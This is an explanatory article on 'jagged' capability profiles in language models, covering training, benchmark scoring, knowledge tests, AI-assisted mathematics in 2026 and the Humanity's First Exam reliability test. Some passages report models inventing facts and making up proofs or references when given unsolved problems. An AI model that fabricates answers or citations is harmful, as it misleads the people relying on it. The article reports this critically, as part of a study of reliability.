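# Jagged capability profiles in language models: wide knowledge, elementary failures and the limits of human yardsticks

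## How language models are trained and tested, and where the word "jagged" came from

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of mostly human writing to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions, reason through problems and operate other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their strengths and weaknesses do not go together as they do in people. Anyone who can do research mathematics can also count, for example, but this cannot be assumed of a model. This uneven pattern is usually called a jagged capability profile.

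Events in late November 2026 are a clear example of jagged capability. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in number theory. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying he found it "working with Claude". The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Three days later, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented a set of elementary questions that leading models still make mistakes on. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four,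 and models from several companies get it wrong.

### How a model learns

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeats one exercise an enormous number of times. It receives a text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A good model puts a high probability on "deserved" or "expected" and almost none on "grapes". A separate program then compares the guess with the word that really came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, to make the right word a little more probable. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion parameters. The model learns about subjects such as chemistry or medieval law because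 that knowledge helps it predict text, without anyone entering facts one by one.

Before text reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A model may therefore receive "barrier" as one or two tokens rather than seven letters. To count the r's, it must have learned from other text how those tokens are spelled. Many models have learned this, but counting letters is still less straightforward for them than for a person who can see the letters.

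Images go through a similar conversion. The system typically divides an image into small patches, encodes each patch as numbers and processes them together with the tokens of the question. Answering even a simple question about an image therefore takes several steps. *DecoyCount* (2026), a set of counting tasks with deliberate distractors, separates these steps. A model has to find the right kind of object, decide what counts as one object, exclude reflections, depictions and printed numerals, and then count. A mistake at any step produces a wrong number, which doesn't by itself show where the mistake happened.

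A pretrained network continues text and does little else. To make it a usable assistant, developers train it on conversations and instructions, and pay people to compare several replies and pick the best, as The Yale Review describes. The next stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, became very important in 2025. The model attempts many problems, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Raschka explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that an answer is checkable if a fixed procedure can mark it, which in practice has mostly meant mathematics and computer code. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes that models trained this way develop strategies resembling reasoning without anyone supplying them, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations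 and going back and forth over it.

Those intermediate steps are called test-time reasoning, which is text or other computation that the model produces before its answer. More reasoning often improves the answer, but it also costs more. Many commercial models now let the customer choose how much reasoning to apply to a question, according to Simon Willison's review of 2025, excerpted in *The Year in LLMs*. Two scores for the same model can therefore reflect quite different amounts of reasoning.

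This last training stage is an obvious possible cause of the unevenness. A proof or a program either passes or fails. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, notes that creative writing, philosophy and even some sciences offer no such clear signal. One would expect models to improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to mark. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) raise the same possibility in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, but as something for developers to measure, and they had not tested it themselves.

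### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. GSM-8K, for instance, contains more than eight thousand primary-school math word problems. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items the model gets right.

Accuracy from one attempt per item doesn't show how consistently a model answers, which matters a great deal for elementary tasks. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so they can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Researchers therefore use two other measures: pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If a model has a 90% chance on every item and its attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and its pass^4 is 0.9⁴, about 66%. A model that always solves nine items in ten and never solves the tenth gets 90%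 on both measures. The two models have the same accuracy, but a person relying on them would have very different experiences. Kelly and colleagues report both measures for this reason, arguing that the usual benchmarks show how well a model can perform but miss how badly it can perform.

Two further things can make a score misleading. The first is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. A model that has seen the answer may simply be recalling it. The Yale Review cites OpenAI's GPT-4, which did extremely well on programming problems that appeared before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Harder problems might account for some of that drop, but only if the difficulty rose just as the training data ended. The standard remedy is to write new items and keep them private. Kelly and colleagues wrote their own questions and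 released only about a fifth of them.

The other is the harness, the software around a model during a test. It controls what the model sees, what it can remember between steps, and whether it can run a calculator, search the web or try again. A model's arithmetic errors largely disappear when it has a calculator, though the network itself has not changed. Kelly and colleagues used single questions with single replies so that their results would reflect the model and not its tools. That suited their purpose, but most people now use models inside some harness, so their results depend on the combined system.

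The Riemann proof and the mug question differ in this way. Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, whereas the mug question allows one unaided reply. This difference in set-up probably doesn't fully explain the contrast. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a comparison with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. Models can therefore reach new mathematics without months of guidance, so the result on the mug question still needs explaining.

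### Putting different tests on one scale

A model that scores 90% on one test and 40% on another does not necessarily have an uneven profile, because the second test may be harder for everyone. Comparing the two scores requires knowing how people score on each test.

Say five people take a ten-point test and score 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. Their average is 6. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from that average: square each distance (9, 1, 0, 1 and 9), average the squares to get 4, and take the square root, which is 2. A z-score is then the distance of any score from the average, counted in standard deviations:

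z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the score in question, μ the average of the reference group and σ its standard deviation. A model that scores 10 on this test has a z-score of (10 − 6) / 2 = +2. A model that scores 3 has −1.5.

Morris and colleagues calculate z-scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model scored 13.20, a z-score of +1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. If human scores follow a bell curve, the model scored in the top few per cent of people on the first test and in roughly the bottom sixth on the second.

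They offer these figures as an illustration, and such a profile describes only one model at one date, compared with one group of people. People have to qualify to sit the AIME, so they are far better at mathematics than the general public, and the model's peak would be even higher if it were compared with ordinary adults. The valley disappeared in the next generation, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on the same puzzles, or +0.47.

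### From a frontier to an intelligence

The word "jagged" entered the discussion in September 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven co-authors posted a paper on a field experiment with management consultants. They described a "jagged technological frontier". AI easily does the tasks inside this frontier, while other tasks that look about as difficult fall outside it.

On 25 July 2024, Karpathy posted about a similar term, "jagged intelligence", presenting it as his own. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the consultants' paper. Within half an hour of his post, Karpathy had agreed that the idea was the same and wondered whether he had come across it before. O'Toole (2026) recounts the exchange in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and thinks the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term.

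Many later discussions start from the examples in that post. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Karpathy listed a model that thought 9.11 was larger than 9.9, senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and a claim by ChatGPT-4o that "barrier" contains two r's. Models of the time could identify "thousands of species of dogs or flowers" but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. He did not consider any of these failures fundamental and expected better training to fix them. He was largely right about that list, and by April 2026 Metz could report that many of the weaknesses people had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had gone.

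"Jagged frontier" and "jagged intelligence" describe different things. A frontier is a boundary within a collection of tasks. One can map it by trying the tasks, without any view about what kind of thing is doing them, and the map changes whenever the model or its harness does. "Jagged intelligence" describes a mind and implies a comparison with other minds. Karpathy made that comparison openly, writing that knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated in people and grow together from birth to adulthood, but that this is not true of models. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, he went further and proposed that developers are "summoning ghosts" rather than growing animals, since the network, the data and the pressures of training all differ from those that formed human beings.

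Some scholars reject the comparison between language models and people. They argue, as The Yale Review explains, that a model is more like a library or a printing press than a person, and that giving it an IQ test seems natural because we habitually treat it as an individual mind. This objection applies to the idea of a jagged *intelligence*, but not to that of a jagged frontier.

In April 2025 Mollick suggested another variant, "Jagged AGI", for models that outperform people in enough areas to change things but are too unreliable to use without human expertise (quoted in Willison, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats "artificial jagged intelligence" as a term already in use and credits Karpathy with "jagged intelligence". Gans uses the longer term for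 performance that is excellent on one request and confidently wrong on a similar one.

Gans, an economist, also gave the idea a mathematical form. He places all tasks along a line, with the tasks a language model has mastered scattered on it at random. Between two mastered tasks a and b the language model has to interpolate, and its expected squared error at a task x is (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a). The error is zero at either end and largest in the middle of the gap, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 units, their average length is 5. But a user who brings tasks from anywhere on the line lands in a long gap 80% of the time, so the average gap the user meets is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. People therefore run into weak spots more often than a plain average of the gaps would suggest. Doubling the number of mastered tasks shrinks the gaps to 1 and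 4, which halves the error but leaves the proportions unchanged.

The result is neat, though much of it follows from the assumptions. Gans assumes that the gaps are random at the start and that progress thins them out evenly. Developers instead look for embarrassing failures and train on them, and how much this makes the capability profile more even would have to be measured.

### Jagged compared with what?

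Karpathy wrote twice in his post that models succeed and fail "by human standards", and the definition of jaggedness depends on that qualification. Morris and colleagues make explicit that a profile is jagged only relative to a reference, in this case the human pattern. A model that scored two standard deviations above the human average on every test would have a smooth profile, as would one that scored two below on every test.

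People's abilities are uneven too, and an excellent accountant may be hopeless at reading maps. On a scale of z-scores, the human average is zero on every test by definition, but hardly anyone scores zero on all of them. A model's unevenness therefore sets it apart from people only if its peaks and valleys are larger than those found in individuals, or fall in combinations that people rarely show, such as skill at research mathematics together with trouble counting mugs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores are three standard deviations apart, but how unusual that is depends on how often a person has a gap of that size between the same two abilities, which can't be worked out from two averages.

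A jagged profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs sharply from the usual pattern in people. This definition leaves open what the strengths and weaknesses of current models are, once contamination, harness and date are accounted for, and whether measures designed for people, from "expert level" to IQ, describe such a profile at all.

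## What is superhuman about a model's knowledge

Calling a model's knowledge superhuman may mean that it covers more fields than anyone could study, or that it includes more facts about a field than the experts know. It can also mean that the model recalls those facts reliably, or that it can use them to work out something new. Coverage is the easiest to establish. Models also know more about a field than many of its experts, though probably not more than narrow specialists. Reliability varies greatly between models, and what models can do with their knowledge changed a great deal in 2026.

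### Fifteen thousand lifetimes of reading

Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English, that is roughly 11 trillion words. Now take a keen reader who manages 250 words a minute for two hours a day, every day for 70 years:

250 × 120 × 365 × 70 ≈ 770 million words

Reading the training text would take about 15,000 such lifetimes. Even somebody who read for sixteen hours a day would need more than 1,800 lifetimes. The estimate is crude, since training text includes computer code and near-duplicate pages, and people learn a great deal without reading. But no plausible change to the assumptions would close the gap.

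A person also has to choose. Ten years spent on law are ten years away from chemistry, whereas pretraining covers both at once.

Models forget some of their training text because they are too small to store a copy of it. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, or one for about every 37 training tokens. Models tend to retain facts that many documents repeat and often lose those that appear in only a few. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues showed that accuracy on a factual question rose with the number of relevant documents in the pretraining data.

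### Questions written by experts

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and its hardest 198 make up GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, reports in its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* that experts with PhDs answer 65% of GPQA questions correctly. Skilled non-experts get 34%, even with web access. Guessing among the four options would yield 25%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed a GPQA Diamond score of 96.0% for the new model and scores between 92.6% and 95.3% for five others.

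Leading models are therefore well ahead of the typical PhD on these questions, but the benchmark can no longer distinguish them from one another. Its questions have also been public since 2023, so contamination may account for some of the score.

Humanity's Last Exam is broader and harder. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, compiled its 2,500 questions with the help of about a thousand experts. One question is about translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another is about the tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*). The organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly.

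Scores started very low and rose quickly. In early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its stronger o1 about 8%. By 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Artificial Analysis later measured 55.5% for Claude Fable 5, using only the 2,158 questions without images. OpenAI's September table lists 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, with tools. These set-ups differ too much for the last few scores to measure progress exactly.

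Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own domains. No individual would come close to that on the whole exam, because knowing hummingbird anatomy doesn't help with Biblical Hebrew. A model that gets more than half of it right has broader knowledge than any person, but a specialist would probably still outscore it on any single narrow topic.

Two features of the exam make models look worse than they are. First, the organisers chose questions largely because models had got them wrong. A quiz made up only of questions a professor had got wrong would likewise be a poor guide to what that professor knows. Second, some of the official answers are unreliable. FutureHouse, another research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Artificial Analysis now also runs a refined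 set of 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half reasoning.

### Knowing when not to answer

Most exams give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so they reveal little about reliability and may even make it worse. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average and declining scores nothing, so guessing is always the better choice. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and three colleagues, argues that this rule has encouraged overconfidence in the later stages of training. Its test of factual recall subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A guess then scores an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

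The test covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced it with a harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, after removing questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54 to Claude Fable 5.1's 46.

The published figures are enough to estimate each model's percentages of right and wrong answers. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Claude Fable 5.1 must have got about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it failed to answer correctly. If c is its percentage of correct answers, then its net score is c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54, so c is about 59.

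| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but only about three in four of the answers it gave were right, compared with more than nine in ten for Gemini 4 Carbon. Which model counts as knowing more depends on whether the person asking can spot a mistake.

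Contamination doesn't seem to explain these results. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

The best models now invent facts much less often than they used to. When the original test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the lowest hallucination rate was 28%, and that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times as high. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. The questions have changed, and a model could reach 0% by declining to answer every question, but the trend is probably real. Monperrus (2026) found something similar on a small scale when he asked 29 models about his own life, where he could easily catch errors. Several leading models, including the GPT-5 family, invented nothing.

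### Facts that work in only one direction

A model can also recall a fact in one direction but not in the other. Berglund, Tong, Kaufmann and colleagues named this "the reversal curse" in a 2023 paper of that title. They trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 further on made-up statements, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to produce Hawthorne's name than a random one. Real facts showed a similar effect. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but only 33% of the time when given the parent and asked for the famous child.

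The cause is how models are trained. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A but does little to change the probability of A after B. People have a mild form of the same problem, such as difficulty reciting the alphabet backwards, but an adult who has just learned who composed a piece can normally name the composer from the piece and the piece from the composer.

Golovneva and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), later trained models on text in both normal and reverse order, keeping names intact, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly. Berglund and colleagues had already noticed that a model can easily reverse a statement in its prompt. In a direct comparison, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models generalise more flexibly from information in the prompt than from the same information learned in further training. The models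 can therefore do the logic, but they lack a way to retrieve a stored fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. Since training text states well-known facts in both orders, the weakness will probably last longest for obscure ones.

### Dwarkesh Patel's question

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, used to ask why systems that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He thought even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice, for example, that two separate medical findings together pointed to a cure.

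One possible explanation for why models' wide knowledge has not led to more discoveries is that they lacked the ability to reason beyond what they had read. Another, which follows from the reversal curse, is that a model does not connect two facts stored in its parameters unless something brings both into the text it is working on. People can make connections when their minds wander, but a model computes only when someone runs it, and until recently most people ran it for a few seconds at a time. Models also invent false connections, so if a model proposes a thousand and only three are good, somebody has to identify those three before they count as a discovery.

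These explanations predict different results from giving models more time and automatic checking. If models cannot reason, they should only produce more nonsense. If their trouble is retrieval and sorting, they should produce discoveries, first in mathematics, where checking is easiest.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians released the second round of First Proof, a test of ten research-level problems graded by paid experts. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which used the same model but let it consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck, solved six or seven. Given an unsolved problem, a basic model tends to answer that it is too hard or to make up a proof or a reference. The extra models check its work and prompt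 it to continue. In one case a model carried out a strategy that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

This fits the second explanation fairly well. The core model stayed the same, and persistence and checking raised the score.

In August Anthropic described a theorem about the zeros of the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem came out of a request to Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it extended earlier mathematicians' ideas in a way that they had not, which is close to the kind of connection Patel had in mind. In September OpenAI released two results on prime numbers obtained with GPT-6 Astra. One concerns the distance between primes. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the distance to 240, and the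 new proof reduces it to 186.

The next result was about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for two grids with n rows each. Over several decades researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many suspected that the true value was 2. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4. On 24 November it published a 111-page proof, part of which a computer has checked, that no method can have a lower exponent. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if this is right, multiplying large matrices must take substantially longer than writing down their entries. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, reducing the exponent from 3 to 9/4 cuts the number of steps from a trillion to a billion. Human experts could follow the method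 well enough to explain it. By 27 October the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written one such explanation, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026).

The Riemann proof is much harder to read. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves the standard formulation of the hypothesis, and ran several separate proof checkers. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

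MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the work. He says that he steered the search, starting with an easier setting and moving to another that might let him combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. A collaborator who supplies a crucial step in the best-known open problem in mathematics is reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have done it alone, and that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from such a long proof. Both points are fair, but they concern Claude's independence and the proof's clarity, not whether Claude reasoned.

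A more serious objection is that AI companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so the list might contain only problems that happened to suit machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, considers this a reasonable doubt about the earlier results but not about the Riemann hypothesis result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him pointing out that people had named the hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as the one to watch. First Proof addresses the same objection differently, by having its organisers choose the problems.

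This record contradicts the old view that models know a great deal but cannot reason. Riemer and Peter argued a version of that view in January 2026, writing that a benchmark measures only a model's performance on the test and that developers in effect cram for the exam. Cramming could explain a rising score on Humanity's Last Exam, but nobody can cram for a problem whose answer no one knows. A model's proof of a theorem does not, however, refute their narrower warning that an exam score is a poor guide to how a model will do in a job.

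Models may now even be better at mathematical reasoning than at recalling facts. GPT-6 Astra solves 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but only 57.2% of Humanity's Last Exam. Faulty official answers probably account for part of that difference. Much of the rest may come from questions like the one about the hummingbird, where a model can't work out the number of tendons by reasoning if it never read the relevant fact or didn't retain it.

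## What counts as an elementary failure

An elementary failure is a mistake on a task that nearly everyone can do, such as counting four coffee mugs. These mistakes make a model's capability profile look jagged, whereas a wrong answer about how many tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports only shows a gap in knowledge, since hardly anyone knows the answer.

An elementary failure is a wrong answer to a task that most adults get right quickly, that takes no special training or knowledge, and that has one answer people agree on once they have checked it. The last condition rules out matters of taste and badly worded questions.

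"Most adults" has to mean fewer than all of them, because people make careless mistakes on almost anything. *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026) describes twelve kinds of puzzle modelled on intelligence tests for children. At least 30 people aged 20 to 25 tried each kind at each of three levels of difficulty. Their accuracy ranged from 93% to 100%, and they attributed some of the errors to misclicks. A model therefore doesn't need a perfect score to match them. A workable minimum is that three adults in four get the task right, especially if the others accept the correction as soon as they see it.

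### Letters, trick questions and neon signs

Miscounting the r's in "barrier" is an elementary failure because the definition depends on the task, whatever the cause of the mistake. A model that receives the word as one or two tokens does have a harder job than a reader. A fairer comparison is with a person who hears the word spoken and has to recall the spelling before counting. A poor speller may get the wrong number despite being able to count.

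Models can also get round the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time, which normally gives each letter its own token and makes counting easy. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, could do this as part of its reasoning, and the examples people had shared that summer mostly stopped causing errors. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, because the number of r's in "strawberry" became so famous that later models were probably trained on the answer. A rare or invented word is therefore a better test.

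Trick questions are harder to classify. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. The psychologist Shane Frederick gave this and two similar questions to about 3,400 people, most of them students, and reported in 2005 that only 17% got all three right. The bat-and-ball question needs no expertise and has one clear answer, but too many adults miss it for a wrong answer to count as an elementary failure. A model that answers "ten cents" has made a common human mistake, so the error doesn't make its profile more jagged.

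SimpleBench, a 2024 test of about 200 multiple-choice questions on everyday situations, is a more borderline case. One question gives the number of ice cubes someone drops into a hot frying pan each minute and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is zero because the ice has melted, so no calculation is needed. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the early models, scored 41.7%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 76%. SimpleBench as a whole meets the definition, but some of its questions may not, since the human average was 83.7% and came from only nine people.

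Naming the colours on a neon sign is easy only for people who can see it. A blind adult who can't do it may have no trouble with words, order or counting, so the right comparison is with people who can perceive the material. The same allowance is harder to make for models. A model that accepts only text never received the sign, so its failure means nothing. If a model accepts pictures, the encoding may still lose details such as the faint steam above a mug, much as a short-sighted person without glasses might miss them. Describing the scene in words would help to separate a failure of vision from a failure to count. If the model then gives the right number, it can count, and the trouble lies in its vision. The failure still matters to anyone who needs the model to read photographs.

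### Humanity's First Exam

The mug question comes from Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that are easy for ordinary people. Google DeepMind released it on 24 November 2026, and its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam. The main score depends on whether a model gets the questions right every time.

Kelly and colleagues started with posts on X and Reddit about silly mistakes by new models. They added public lists of failures and school-level reasoning exams to make a trial set of 500 questions. They sorted these into 23 narrow skills, such as simple arithmetic and following an instruction that goes against what the model would normally write.

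They then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, and be solvable with common sense or ordinary perception. A mistake on it had to look absurd coming from a leading model, a quality they call "shock value". At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. These rules left 321 questions, of which 136 became the seeds of the final exam. They cover 20 of the 23 skills.

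Each seed has three variants, making a family of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 families include pictures and 57 are text only. Some skills have very few questions, such as cause and effect with two families and arithmetic with three, so the exam provides little evidence about any one of these skills.

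Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times, without letting them search the web or run code. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol with 97.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 96.8%.

The main score is much stricter, because a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts. The top five models passed 85.8% of families on average. Faisal lists 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6% for the weakest of the 18. With only 136 families, chance could move Astra's score by four or five points in either direction, so small differences between the top models mean little.

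Astra fails one family in thirteen and gets about one answer in 45 wrong. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misread the family score as meaning that Astra gets roughly one easy question in thirteen wrong.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

Some simple probability shows how strict the family score is. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chances that all k attempts succeed (pass^k) and that at least one does (pass@k) are:

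pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.98 and k = 4, pass^4 is 0.98⁴, or about 92%, while pass@4 is above 99.9999%.

The 92% matches Astra's family score only by coincidence, because passing a family takes sixteen correct answers, not four. If Astra's slips were independent, its accuracy of 97.8% would give a family score of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%.

Astra's real score is 22 points higher, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families rather than spread evenly over the exam. The published figures are enough to estimate how strongly. With an error rate of 2.2%, a family of sixteen answers contains 0.35 mistakes on average. Only 7.6% of families contain any mistake, so those families must average 0.35 / 0.076, or between four and five wrong answers each. If the mistakes were independent, a failed family would average just over one.

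Two different patterns would produce four or five wrong answers. Astra might get one of the four questions wrong every time, because it can't handle something in that picture or wording. Or it might get each of the four wrong a quarter of the time, because it is weak at the skill. The averages don't show which pattern is more common. Either way, Astra is almost perfectly reliable on most families and quite unreliable on a few, which is different from being able to do everything on the exam and making occasional random errors.

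Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer removes occasional slips, but it makes a persistent mistake look more certain. If a model is right 90% of the time on a question, the majority answer from five independent attempts is right 99% of the time. If it is right only 20% of the time, the majority answer is right 6% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues compare the family score with a more generous one, family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. The top five models all score 100% on family pass@4. The gap between the two scores is meant to separate what a model can do from what it does consistently, and it ranges from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 points.

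This works well for the leading models, because an accuracy of 96% or more could hardly come from luck, but less well for the weaker ones. A model that can see roughly how many mugs are in a picture and guesses among four likely numbers has a 68% chance of getting the right one at least once in four attempts, even if it can't count mugs. A high pass@4 is therefore weak evidence of an ability when a question has only a few plausible answers.

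### Questions picked because models failed them

Faisal also reports that four human raters tried the seed questions, and every seed in the final exam received at least three correct answers. On a single attempt the raters averaged 90.8%, lower than the 96% to 98% of the top five models. The comparison is not exact, since the models also answered the variants, but the best models now seem to make fewer mistakes than people do on questions chosen to expose elementary failures in models.

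If the 90.8% covers exactly the seeds that were kept, then all four raters were right on about 63% of them, and one of the four was wrong on each of the other 37%. These questions are elementary by any reasonable standard, but a fair number are fiddly enough that someone who isn't paying attention could get them wrong.

The raters made only a single attempt, which gives no family score, so nobody knows how people would do on the exam's main measure. Passing a family takes sixteen correct answers in a row. Someone who was right as often as the raters, with independent errors, would pass 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%, of the families, barely more than the weakest model. Real people would probably do better, because their mistakes also cluster on the harder questions, but 100% is clearly the wrong human standard.

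At least one model had already answered each seed question wrongly, so the exam's percentages don't measure how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong. The true rate must be lower. The exam also can't show that models' mistakes are typically absurd, because its makers selected for absurdity.

The filter let in some questions that models usually answer correctly. Five models made four attempts each, so every question had twenty chances to produce a mistake. A question that each model answers correctly 99% of the time would still produce at least one mistake in 18% of cases, and one that each answers correctly 95% of the time would do so in 64% of cases. On a retest, models will score higher on the questions that got in by chance.

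The choice of the five models may have affected the ranking too. Two came from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and only one from OpenAI (GPT-5.5). A question therefore had more chances to enter the exam through a blind spot peculiar to Google's or Anthropic's models than through one peculiar to OpenAI's. OpenAI's models then took the first two places. If new models share some blind spots with their predecessors, which seems likely, part of that lead may come from the choice of models. This is a reason for caution about Google's loss at its own test, which news reports emphasized.

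Rojas warns, based on the exam, that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% per step, a chain of 23 steps does succeed slightly less than half the time. But the calculation treats every step like a question chosen because a model got it wrong, and assumes that the model never notices and fixes a mistake. The screenwriter John August (2026) points out in *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles* that current models can work on their own for hours. They could not do that if one step in 33 made the whole task fail.

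Future versions of the exam will be no easier to interpret. Google is offering $50,000 in prizes until 15 December for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong, and the winning entries will probably go into the next version. If the exam's makers keep adding questions that models fail, it will always contain some failures, however good the models become.

### Why pictures cause most of the mistakes

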